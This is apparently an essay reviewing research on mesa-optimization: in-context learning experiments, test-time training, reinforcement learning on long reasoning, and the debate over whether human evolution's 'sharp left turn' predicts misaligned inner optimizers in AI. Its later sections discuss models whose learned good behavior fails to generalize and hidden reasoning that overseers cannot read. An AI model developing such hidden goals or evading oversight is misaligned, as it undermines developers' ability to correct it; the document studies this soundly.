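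Lack of storage alone doesn't explain this well. At 32,768 tasks, a memorizing network would have to store about 262,000 numbers. This one had roughly 1.6 million weights and was trained on each task about 3,900 times. Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the network was just memorizing the tasks imprecisely. It did better on new tasks than a blurred version of the memorizing predictor, even with the amount of blur that worked best.

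| Change to the experiment | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|
| Smaller network, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width | Falls to between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks |
| Tasks with 16 or 32 hidden weights, in a larger network | Rises to about 2¹⁵ or 2¹⁶ tasks |
| Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights | Falls, but performance gets worse |
| More layers in the small network | Rises |

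Adding layers made the small network more likely to memorize, even though it gave each pass more computation. If more inference compute always favored general procedures, adding layers should have had the opposite effect. But extra layers also add weights that can store tasks. An experiment with looped layers, which add computation without adding weights, could separate the two effects.

### How training length changes the choice

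Training for longer can also undo in-context learning. In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that transformers can first learn to use the examples in the prompt and later come to rely on answers stored in their weights. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, reproduced this transience and the effect of task diversity in three settings: linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn from a sample. They explain both with one formula:

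log odds of memorizing = γ × t¹⁻ᵅ × (loss gap) − (complexity gap)

Here t is the number of training steps. The loss gap is how much better the memorizing predictor does on the training tasks. The complexity gap is how much more information is needed to describe that predictor. To estimate this gap, they ran file compressors on each predictor's code and data and raised the compressed sizes to a power β. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' behavior.

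The general predictor is simpler, so the model tends to use it early in training. The memorizing predictor fits the training tasks better, and this advantage builds up until it outweighs the difference in complexity and the model switches to memorizing. Marty and colleagues' compression formula describes the same kind of trade-off. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor longer to describe, which delays the switch. If α were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity gap would quadruple the training needed before the switch. The delay is even longer if the loss gap shrinks as tasks are added.

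With only the three fitted constants, the formula closely predicted the trained transformers' outputs, explaining 97% of the variation for linear regression. It also reproduced the finding that wider networks memorize more. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a simplified mathematical model. With a task diversity of 10, the error on new tasks rose during training while the training error kept falling, but with a diversity of 100, both fell.

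Wurgaft and colleagues disagree with Raventós's team about what happens above the threshold. Raventós's team saw networks keep getting closer to ridge regression, even when they trained them four times as long. In the urn experiments, Wurgaft's team saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing even at high diversity. Their formula predicts that networks always switch to memorizing eventually, unless the two predictors become so alike that switching gains nothing. Both teams could be right about real training runs if the switch takes longer than anyone trains.

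These experiments come closest to testing the 2019 toy model, and they support its prediction that diverse tasks favor a general procedure. In the toy model, once there is enough training to learn the search, more training doesn't affect whether the model learns search or heuristics. In the experiments, however, longer training on a moderate number of tasks favored stored answers, as Hubinger and colleagues' informal argument suggests. With many tasks, longer training either strengthened the general procedure or weakened it very slowly.

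They are also relevant to the dispute over whether the difficulty of learning to optimize depends on the tasks. The description of ridge regression stays the same length however many regression tasks there are, which fits the assumption that the difficulty does not depend on them. But ridge regression works only because all the tasks are linear, and when the researchers drew the hidden weights from a different distribution, the networks learned the estimator that was best for that distribution instead. The commenter who expected practical optimizers to rely on knowledge of their domain was therefore also partly right.

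Still, the experiments don't directly compare heuristics with search. The memorizing predictor resembles search more than ridge regression does, because it scores thousands of stored tasks against the examples, while ridge regression can get its answer by solving eight equations. A general procedure may therefore take less inference compute than a memorizing one, and a network that generalizes well isn't necessarily searching.

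### Fitting a prediction and pursuing a goal

Von Oswald's team and Hubinger's team use the term "mesa-optimization" with different things in mind. In the regression experiments, the optimizer adjusts the weights of a small internal model, with the objective of reducing the error on examples it has already seen, and this produces a better prediction. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes this if gradient descent counts as search, but they were mainly concerned with a model that chooses actions according to how well the results serve its objective.

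For example, a network that predicts tomorrow's temperature might fit a line to the past week's readings. Fitting the line minimizes an error, but it does not steer the network toward making the weather more predictable. Even if the network's predictions controlled a heater, the fitting procedure would select the line that best matches past readings, not the prediction that would make later readings easier to match. To select predictions that way, the network would have to represent the effects of its outputs and choose outputs because of those effects. None of the regression experiments test whether networks do this.

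Learning in context can be part of pursuing a goal. Suppose that reinforcement learning trains a network on many pairs of slot machines, with different odds each time. The network can't know in advance which machine pays more, so to earn a high reward it has to learn this during the task by trying both, then favor the better one. A simple rule such as "stay after a win, switch after a loss" could produce some of this behavior, but a network could also estimate each machine's payoff and pick the higher one. Estimating the payoffs would be inner learning, and picking the higher one would resemble goal pursuit.

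Evidence that a model learns from its context is therefore evidence of an ability that a goal-directed system could use. This evidence does not establish whether any search the model has learned has a goal of its own.

### Changing weights during inference

In everything described so far except MesaNet, training has to discover the inner optimizer. In test-time training designs, including MesaNet, developers write the optimizer themselves and the network runs it during inference. Some layers contain a small model that learns from the text as it arrives. Its weights, called fast weights, change with every token or every few tokens, while the rest of the network stays fixed. In DeltaNet, the small model is a linear map, and each new token triggers one gradient step on the error for that token. Titans adds momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. A design by Sun and colleagues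 replaces the linear map with a small neural network.

Another kind of test-time training updates the main model. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues tested a language model with 8 billion parameters on visual puzzles from ARC. Before the model answered each puzzle, they briefly fine-tuned it on that puzzle's examples and altered copies of them. This made it up to six times as accurate as a model they had fine-tuned only beforehand, and it solved 53% of the public validation puzzles.

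Updating all of a model's weights on a token takes about three times as much computation as only reading it, by a common rule of thumb. Training an 8-billion-parameter model for 100 passes over 5,000 tokens of examples takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, as much as writing 1.5 million tokens. A developer can use the same inference budget for a longer chain of thought or for updating the model's weights. Updating the weights helps most when the examples share a pattern that the model can't work out just by reading them.

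Test-time training reduces the need for a network to learn its own optimizer, for the same reason that hard-coded search does. It also blurs the line between training and inference. If developers discard the updates after each task, the model returns to the weights that its original training selected. If they keep the updates, the base optimizer continues to select algorithms while people use the model, and safety tests done before release cover only the earlier weights.

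## Which procedures reinforcement learning on long reasoning selects

The optimizers in the regression experiments only improve a prediction. A reasoning model can use its chain of thought to propose, test and reject whole solutions, but whether it learns to do so depends on which rollouts earn rewards during reinforcement learning.

### A search written as text

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained models on the number game Countdown. One of their examples is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. If the player has to use every number once, a model's reasoning might go like this:

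| Reasoning | Part of the search |
|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, but that leaves out the 30. | Generates a candidate, evaluates it and rejects it |
| 30 + 25 − 3 × 4 = 43, which is too high. | Generates another candidate, evaluates it and rejects it |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from 30, 25 and 3. | Works backward from the target to a smaller problem |
| 30 − 25 + 3 = 8. | Generates a candidate for the smaller problem and accepts it |
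| (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32, with every number used. | Evaluates the complete answer and selects it |

The search stops at the first answer that passes. Any valid answer earns the full reward, so collecting several and ranking them would not increase it. The third line saves the most work, because it reduces the problem from four numbers to three. Wentworth considers this kind of step the most important in general-purpose search.

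Gandhi and colleagues looked for four behaviors of this kind in models' writing: verification (checking a result), backtracking (dropping an approach that fails), subgoal setting, and backward chaining (working back from the goal).

### How a reward for the answer reinforces search

Developers don't have to reward these behaviors directly. In a typical setup, a correct final answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0. Training then raises the probability of tokens in rollouts that score above the average for that problem and lowers the probability of tokens in rollouts that score below it. A behavior becomes more common if rollouts that contain it succeed more often than rollouts that don't.

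Suppose 10% of a model's rollouts include a check of the model's work. Those rollouts succeed 40% of the time, and the rest succeed 20% of the time. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 40 with a check and 180 without one would succeed, so 18% of the successful rollouts would include a check. If developers trained the model only to imitate its successes, and the two success rates stayed the same, each round of training would double the odds that a rollout includes a check. After five rounds, 78% of rollouts would include one. But if the model never checked its work to begin with, there would be no checks for training to reinforce.

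The reward applies to the whole rollout, so a pointless detour in a successful rollout gets the same boost as the step that solved the problem. Over many rollouts, the boosts and reductions for pointless detours roughly cancel out, but training also does little to remove the detours if extra tokens aren't penalized.

Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for each token. If the check in the example takes 1,000 tokens, it raises the expected reward as long as the penalty is below 0.0002 per token. On an easy problem, where a check might raise the success rate only from 95% to 96%, the penalty must be below 0.00001 per token. A penalty between these two values therefore removes checks from easy problems and keeps them on hard ones, provided the model can tell the two apart.

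Length penalties can also remove useful reasoning. In *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) further trained a small reasoning model that averaged 54.5% on five mathematics tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average to 55.0%, while adding a length penalty lowered it to 50.8%. Limiting the number of tokens may do less harm. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 performs best on each problem within a certain range of reasoning lengths, and that stricter token limits greatly reduced compute with little loss of accuracy.

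### What the model has to know beforehand

Gandhi and colleagues gave two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen already showed all four behaviors much more often than Llama. As Qwen improved, it checked its work and backtracked more.

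To test whether this explained the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on examples of Countdown reasoning that showed these behaviors. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level, even when all the solutions in the examples were wrong. Examples of only placeholder text of the same length didn't help. The model therefore needed both more room to write and a procedure that could use it.

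When the examples showed all four behaviors, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification but weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Late in its own training, Qwen largely stopped writing comments about whether a result was too high or too low. It still searched by trying one combination after another until it found a correct one, but it apparently evaluated them in its forward passes instead of in the text.

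### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already does, the original model should solve the same problems as the trained one, given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing trained models with their originals on pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In mathematics, the originals were base models, which have gone through pre-training but not reinforcement learning.

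The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 easy-looking problems that it rarely got right, they found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them.

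Training can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose training raises the success rate on one problem from 10% to 80% but lowers it on another from 1% to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 5.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, which the trained model never solves.

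These results also suggest that reinforcement learning replaces some search with heuristics. If a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts and the trained model solves it in 50%, training has supplied about 5.6 bits of optimization. Best-of-n sampling with a perfect checker could have supplied those bits at inference. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the need to search over whole attempts, even when it teaches the model to search more within each attempt.

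Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's token choices have to change to produce the improvement from reinforcement learning. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 120 problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers let the base model write, but inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and produced 90.5% of the improvement.

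One of these tokens was the opening word, and making the base model begin with "Alright" produced 35% of the improvement. The trained model also wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model, but inserting such words by fixed rules didn't help as much as the trained model's later choices. Choosing when to reconsider and what to try next seems to matter more than the habit of reconsidering.

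The combined responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so even at four percent, the trained model chose about 250 tokens in each. It also had to process every response as it was generated to determine where to intervene. Zhang and colleagues found that another method, which makes the base model's more probable solutions even more probable, gave no consistent improvement on AIME. Reinforcement learning had therefore done more than increase those probabilities.

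In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the effect of training by steering base models' activations. They sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activations that produced the same behavior. The base model then wrote the text, and the reasoning model's activations determined when to steer it and toward which category.

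Steering closed an average of about 76% of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model for four models trained with reinforcement learning alone, while affecting only 5–12% of tokens. For four distilled models, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's written reasoning, it closed about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use procedures it already has, while distillation can teach new ones. However, their tests limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which leaves little room for the long searches that reasoning models can carry out.

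Distillation may also give existing parts of a model new uses. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its distilled version the same reasoning text. They calculated a steering direction from the base model's activations shortly before the text backtracked. Steering with it made the distilled model backtrack, but not the base model. The base model therefore represented something useful for backtracking but didn't use it to backtrack. This fits Venhoff and colleagues' results, in which steering the same base model closed almost none of the gap to the same distilled model.

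### When old skills add up to a new one

Some researchers have found that reinforcement learning does produce new abilities. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which trained models found solutions absent from the base model's attempts. It also describes studies by Yuan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues in which models first learned basic skills separately, then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. The combinations worked on unfamiliar problems. Models that had instead started by imitating complete solutions generalized poorly.

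When a problem requires combining skills, whether training has produced a new ability can be a matter of degree. If solving a problem takes 20 decisions in a row and a base model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate for each decision to 95%, the model solves the problem 36% of the time. For any practical number of attempts, the ability to solve the problem is new, even though the base model could already make each decision correctly some of the time.

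Reinforcement learning would have trouble finding this ability directly, because only about one attempt in a million would earn a reward. Developers can instead start with problems that take only a few of the decisions, then move to longer ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that this ordering can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. In the path-finding experiments described earlier, mixing easy and hard problems similarly let small transformers learn procedures they couldn't learn from hard problems alone.

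Yue and colleagues therefore showed a limit of particular training runs, not of reinforcement learning in general. They suggest that more training, better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might overcome this limit.

### Longer reasoning without deeper passes

A reasoning model might also improve by computing more within each forward pass. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) looks for this by measuring effective depth, roughly the number of layers that do substantial new work before the remaining layers only refine the result. It compares Qwen-2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. Models of the same size have identical architectures, so any difference must come from training.

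One of their measures compares what each layer adds to the hidden state with the hidden state itself. Up to about the middle of the network, many layers erase and replace what is already there. Later layers mostly strengthen it, and the researchers took the point of this change as the effective depth. For another measure, they read a next-token prediction from every layer and noted where it differed from the final prediction by less than half the maximum divergence. The table gives the results on AIME problems.

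| Parameters | Layers | Change from erasing to strengthening: base / distilled | Prediction nears its final form: base / distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 16 / 17 | 23 / 24 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 16 / 16 | 23 / 24 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 30 / 30 | 42 / 41 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 46 / 46 | 59 / 57 |

The distilled models are much better at such problems but don't use more layers than the base models. Other tests supported this. For example, skipping layers in the second half of the network changed later computation much less than skipping earlier ones, in both base and distilled models. The models also didn't use noticeably more layers for harder problems than for simple questions about everyday situations.

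Hu, Zhou and Zhang conclude that reasoning models probably gain from working over longer texts rather than from deeper computation per token. Hu, Gu and colleagues extend this conclusion to reasoning models generally in their survey. If this conclusion is right, the extra search that training selects happens mainly in the chain of thought. Such a model would need to write more to search more, and its hidden search within a forward pass would remain about as limited as in its base model.

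The researchers tested only distilled models, so the result doesn't directly cover reinforcement learning. But Venhoff and colleagues' experiments suggest that distillation changes a model's internal procedures more than reinforcement learning does. If distillation doesn't increase effective depth, reinforcement learning probably doesn't either.

The measures of effective depth are rough. The researchers acknowledge that the prediction measure is somewhat unstable. On grade-school problems, it put the smallest distilled model's effective depth at layer 1, compared with layer 22 for its base model. Effective depth also counts layers without identifying what they compute, so a model could learn a different procedure without its effective depth changing.

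Separate evidence suggests that training on long texts helps models reason. *Longer Context, Deeper Thinking* (2025) compared models with the same architecture and the same fine-tuning on reasoning examples but different amounts of earlier training on long texts. The models that handled long texts better also reasoned better, even on short problems.

### How a longer text changes the model's representations

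Although a reasoning model doesn't seem to use more layers, its activations change as it writes more text. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo et al., 2026) studied QwQ-32B, a reasoning model based on Qwen, as it solved puzzles about rearranging blocks. Disguised versions of the puzzles replace the normal terms with unrelated words, so "pick up" might become "attack". QwQ solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles, and its base model solved 21%. On one disguised version, QwQ solved 35%, writing about 16,000 tokens on average, and its base model solved none.

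Over about the first 7,000 tokens of QwQ's reasoning, its activations for the same action under different names became more alike, as if the model were learning what the action does regardless of what it is called. Around that point, QwQ usually moved from examining single actions to combining them into plans.

To test whether this change helps, the researchers took activations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in attempts at other puzzles. Accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points for some disguises. In early layers, even random vectors helped, perhaps because they weakened the words' misleading ordinary meanings. From layer 20 on, the activations from successful attempts helped more than random vectors.

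The base model's activations changed in much the same way when it read QwQ's text, so it seems to have already had this ability to adapt. Training led QwQ to write the long texts in which the adaptation happens.

This lets a model benefit from inference compute without comparing more plans. The early part of the text gives the model a better understanding of the problem's terms, which can improve the heuristics that suggest each later step. This resembles in-context learning more than search. The study covers one model and one type of puzzle, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit of long reasoning in general comes from such changes.

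### Whether later attempts build on earlier ones

A model can also learn within a chain of thought, by using failed attempts to choose what to try next. Qu and colleagues divide the text into episodes, such as successive attempts separated by words like "Wait" or "Alternatively". The earlier episodes serve as training data for the later ones, although the weights change only during reinforcement learning. Training a model to learn this way on each new problem is a form of meta-reinforcement learning, because the procedure that reinforcement learning selects is itself a way of learning by trial and error.

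Qu and colleagues measure how well such a procedure uses its compute by its cumulative regret:

regret = Σ (best achievable success rate − model's success rate)

Regret is a sum with one term for each number of episodes, equal to the best achievable success rate minus the model's. To measure the model's rate, researchers cut off its reasoning after that many episodes and make it answer. Suppose the best achievable rates after one, two and three episodes are 40%, 60% and 80%, and the model's rates are 40%, 45% and 50%. Its regret is 0 + 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. Regret stays low if the model makes good use of every episode, so a low value means the model does well whatever its token budget.

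Because no one knows the best achievable rates for real problems, Qu and colleagues checked whether a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 became more accurate as it wrote more episodes. In solutions with 6 to 10 episodes, each additional episode generally raised accuracy. In solutions with 41 to 45, accuracy didn't rise steadily and sometimes fell. It often worked better to stop the reasoning earlier, sample several answers from that point and take the most common one.

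Qu and colleagues attribute this to outcome rewards, which reinforce every episode in a successful rollout equally. But the model they tested had learned by imitating R1, so the result is only indirect evidence about models trained with outcome rewards. The solutions with the most episodes may also come from problems the model was already stuck on. Still, majority voting succeeded, which shows that the model could have made better use of what it had already written.

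They then added a reward for progress, meaning how much an episode changes the chance of reaching a correct answer. An episode can earn this reward without containing a correct answer, for example by ruling out a tempting mistake. The small reasoning model mentioned earlier reached 55.9% with this reward and 55.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Another small model, which started at 44.9%, reached 47.1% with the reward and 46.0% without it. The new method also used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. These gains are modest, but they show that the choice of reward affects how well a model uses long reasoning as well as how long it reasons.

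Some of the later episodes may not be search. Kang and colleagues found in a 2025 study, cited in the survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, that reasoning models mostly confirm their answers when they reconsider them. But training on texts that included this reconsideration made the models' first answers more accurate. Training on written checks can therefore improve a model's heuristics even when the checks rarely change its answers.

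### Turning search back into heuristics

AlphaGo Zero was designed to use this effect by training its network to imitate its own tree search. David Silver and colleagues reported in 2017 that the finished program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search, while the network alone was rated 3,055. Training on millions of games had turned much of what the search found into heuristics, but the search still added more than 2,000 points, partly because better heuristics also suggested better moves for it to examine.

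In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study the same process in language models. They define internalization as a change to a network's weights that lets it carry out a procedure in far fewer steps than before. To produce it, they trained transformers to write out every intermediate step of a calculation, then removed the written steps a few at a time as training continued.

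One task was to keep a running total modulo some number, like a clock hand that moves forward by a different amount each time. After internalization, the transformer gave the final total without writing the intermediate ones. With the same number of parameters, wide networks learned this more reliably than deep ones. If each written step became a step in a later layer, we would expect deep networks to do better because they have more layers for those steps. The networks may instead have found shortcuts that process many inputs in parallel.

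Such shortcuts can fail on unfamiliar inputs. As the researchers removed more written steps, the transformers became less accurate on inputs distributed differently from the training data. For example, a network might add up all the inputs at once and learn which position goes with each total, which would fail for totals that were rare in training. The written procedure can handle those cases because each step still resembles steps from training. Millidge described this same dependence on generalization in amortized optimizers.

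Internalization can also produce heuristics that direct training would be unlikely to find. Tsilivis and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer transformer that must determine whether a hidden subset of its input digits contains an odd number of ones. Learning this from questions and answers alone is computationally hard, because knowing only part of the subset is almost no help in predicting the answer. If developers train the transformer on written steps and gradually remove them, it learns to answer in a single pass. The longer procedure gives gradient descent a path to the shorter one, which makes the shorter one more reachable in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

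More inference compute can therefore lead training to produce both more search and better heuristics, and the balance depends on how hard a problem is for the model. Suppose that each independent attempt succeeds with probability p and that the model can recognize a correct answer. A second attempt then raises its chance of success by

p(1 − p)

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, a second independent attempt raises the chance of success by about 1 percentage point when p is 1%, 25 points when p is 50%, and 1 point when p is 99%. Training that raises p from 1% to 50% therefore makes further search much more valuable. If p then rises to 99%, a second attempt adds almost nothing, and even a small length penalty should remove it. A model that keeps training on harder problems should therefore search less on those it already solves reliably and more on those it has only begun to solve.

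Current models follow this pattern imperfectly. According to Hu, Gu and colleagues, these models often write far too much on simple problems and reason too little on complex ones. Shojaee and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models wrote more as puzzles became harder, up to a point, and then wrote less even though they had tokens left.

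## Whether the comparison with human evolution applies to AI training

The 2019 argument about heuristics compares optimization during training with optimization while a model runs. Some AI safety researchers make a similar comparison between natural selection and human learning, which came to do far more of the optimization. Natural selection shaped human brains over millions of years. Those brains then learned so much faster than genes could change that people went from stone tools to computers with nearly the same genes.

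By analogy, gradient descent might produce a model whose own learning is faster than its training. The essay *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) credits this argument to the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who calls the event a sharp left turn. The model's abilities would carry over to many new areas, but the good behavior it learned in training might not. People similarly use contraception, although natural selection favors genes that leave more descendants. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) restates the concern as one about misaligned mesa-optimizers.

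### Pope's account of the human case

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks that this analogy fails because evolution wasted nearly all of the learning that brains did. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain makes two updates per second and that a generation lasts 20 years. That comes to about 1.2 billion updates per generation, during which natural selection takes a single step. In most species, what an animal has learned disappears when it dies. Human culture passes some of it on. If only one part in 10,000 survives, each generation still gains

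1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

times as much as it would from one step of selection. This treats a brain update and a step of selection as equally useful, and Pope thinks the brain update is probably better.

On this account, human progress sped up when learning that used to be lost began to accumulate, which didn't require a sudden improvement in brains. Other animals' brains also make many updates per generation, so frequent updates alone weren't enough.

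To reproduce this situation, AI developers would have to train a learner from scratch for a billion steps, use the result to adjust the design slightly, and then delete the learner. Instead, they put their compute into large training runs in which the model keeps what it learns through gradient descent. Pope cites experiments with model-agnostic meta-learning, a two-level method that trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. The method used 10 to 40 times more compute in the inner loop than in the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner loop.

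Developers do discard some learning, since they usually train each new model from scratch. But Pope points out that each leading model is trained with far more compute than the one before. If training compute grows fivefold with each model, reusing the compute from all earlier models would add only 25% to the newest model's total.

Developers also discard their experiments. Pope doubted that tuning GPT-4 had used even as much compute as its final training run. Denain and Wu's spending figures suggest that he may have underestimated this kind of work, since in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research compute as on final runs. That ratio is still far smaller than a factor of a billion.

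### How much the human case can tell us

Pope concludes that the human jump is no evidence at all for a similar jump in AI. Whether that follows depends on how likely the jump would have been if inner optimizers have no general tendency to leap ahead. By Bayes' rule,

odds after = odds before × P(jump | general tendency) ÷ P(jump | no general tendency)

Soares's argument works only if the last probability is close to zero. Pope puts it close to one, because he thinks evolution's wastefulness alone explains the jump. The two probabilities then cancel out and the odds stay the same.

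Suppose someone initially gives the general tendency a 10% chance and thinks it would make the jump certain. If the jump was also certain without the tendency, their estimate stays at 10% after learning that the jump happened. If the jump had a 50% chance without the tendency, their estimate rises to 18%. If the jump had only a 10% chance without it, their estimate rises to 53%.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, disputes Pope's claim that human evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he imagines that civilization had instead developed steadily over millions of years, with people consciously trying to maximize their genetic fitness. He argues that this history would have been reassuring, so the actual history must be at least slight evidence for a sharp left turn. This seems right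 unless Pope's explanation is certain, so it would be easier to defend the claim that evolution provides little evidence.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, doubts that anyone understands the human jump well enough to be so confident. In a critical comment on Pope's post, he lists many ways animals already pass on what they gain during their lives. Parents teach their young, mothers' hormones affect development before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. Many species evolved ways to pass on such information because it is so useful. Kulveit finds it suspicious that such a large advantage would have gone unused until humans came along.

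He suggests that culture may have been a second evolutionary process, one that ran across many brains and lasted longer than any of them. Through it, humans could discover things like fire, language and trade much faster than through genetic evolution. To show how this differs from Pope's account, he imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string gives a human ancestor a 50% fitness advantage. Our ancestors might have been able to pass on far more than 128 bits for a very long time before anyone found the string. Progress would then have jumped without any change in how much they could transmit.

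Another commenter on Pope's post suggests a possible fix to the argument. Each human generation may pass on more useful knowledge than the last, while in other animals the amount stays about the same. This keeps Pope's emphasis on accumulation but doesn't explain what started it. Kulveit's objection therefore makes the human case harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show that AI training shares the cause.

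### Pope's three conditions

Pope lists three things an AI developer would have to do to get a sharp left turn for the same reasons as in human evolution:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose loss function doesn't mention human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run without any supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

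In humans, the inner optimizer is the brain. Its loss function combines prediction errors with built-in rewards, such as those for food and sex. It doesn't include the number of descendants, which Pope says would provide feedback too rarely and too late to guide a brain's learning. He compares a developer who met all three conditions to a carmaker that used land mines as hubcaps.

Mowshowitz thinks Pope's conditions demand too much. He argues that an inner optimizer could be dangerous even if nobody created it deliberately or could easily see it. It would only need to be better than the outer process at the relevant kinds of optimization, and he sees no reason why that would require an advantage of billions of times. Hubinger and colleagues were likewise concerned about optimizers that nobody designed. If AI training doesn't meet Pope's conditions, a repeat of the human mechanism is therefore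 unlikely, but that doesn't rule out a mesa-optimizer.

### Whether a chain of thought is like a lifetime

After reasoning models appeared, a commenter on Pope's post asked one of its reviewers whether very long chains of thought on hard problems now roughly meet the three conditions. The reviewer, who had credited the post with making them stop using the standard evolution analogies, replied that a chain of thought differs from an organism's life in two ways. Training can update a model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution can't write an animal's experiences into its genes. The model also keeps the representations of human values it already has, because it doesn't restart from scratch after each chain of thought.

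The reviewer also pointed out that the "lifetime" could mean one chain of thought or all the chains of thought in training. The comparison depends even more on whether one counts steps, compute or the information that carries over.

Counting steps makes the analogy look fairly strong. A rollout of 100,000 tokens takes 100,000 forward passes before the next weight update, about 12,000 times fewer than the brain updates in Pope's estimate. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second would reach 1.2 billion in about nine months. But these aren't the same kind of step. Pope's own test for an evolution-style inner optimizer is to look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times more often than the outer optimizer does. In an ordinary transformer, writing a token changes the text the model can read, but no weights. (Designs with fast weights, which change as the model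 reads, come closer to passing his test.)

Counting compute makes the analogy with human evolution look much weaker. If developers use every rollout in reinforcement learning, the inner process (generating rollouts) gets a third as much compute as the outer one (updating the weights). If they discard 999 of every 1,000 rollouts, it gets about 330 times as much. For the inner process to get a billion times as much, they would have to generate 3 billion rollouts for each one they used.

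The information that carries over is harder to measure, because training learns from the text of a rollout as well as its reward. A pass/fail reward provides at most one bit per rollout, similar to evolution's feedback on whether an animal reproduced, but that bit only determines whether training reinforces the text the model wrote. If a model discovers a useful trick 40,000 tokens into a proof, training can directly raise the probability of writing that trick again. An animal that invents a better way to hunt may have more offspring, but its genes don't contain the invention.

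On this measure, training on rollouts already resembles a species with culture more than one without it, which supports the reviewer's first difference. The second difference is weaker evidence about safety, because a model can represent human values without using them to choose among plans.

The reviewer expected developers to move toward hidden reasoning like Coconut's, and thought this would remove the ability to update weights based on what a chain of thought contains. That may be an overstatement, since gradient descent can still adjust a model based on its hidden states. But people and other models would have much more trouble reading that reasoning and deciding what to reward in it.

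### Agents that keep notes

An ordinary chat model has the bottleneck that Pope describes in animals. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then asking about it in a new chat. What the model learned in the first conversation is gone. An agent with persistent memory can instead write its findings to a file and read them during its next task.

Pope's calculation can give a rough idea of how much this might matter. If one part in 10,000 of the learning in a task survives, a 100,000-token task contributes 10 steps of progress, and a 100-million-token agent run contributes 10,000. But this treats one token as equal to one weight update, which probably greatly overstates the effect of the notes, because a weight update can draw on many rollouts and adjust billions of weights at once. In a reply to a commenter, Pope guessed that learning from context and learning from training are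 equally efficient to within a factor of ten. He thought that learning from context mostly helps in situations similar to those a model has already seen.

Without persistent memory, a model forgets nearly all the text it processes after training. The training run of 10²⁶ operations in the earlier example covers about 170 trillion tokens, and the same amount of compute can then run the model on 500 trillion. Saving all of that text would give the next model roughly three times as much to learn from as the original training run did. Some of it would be more valuable than ordinary training text because it would include new information, such as the results of experiments. Even so, it seems unlikely to produce a jump on the scale of Pope's 100,000-fold speedup.

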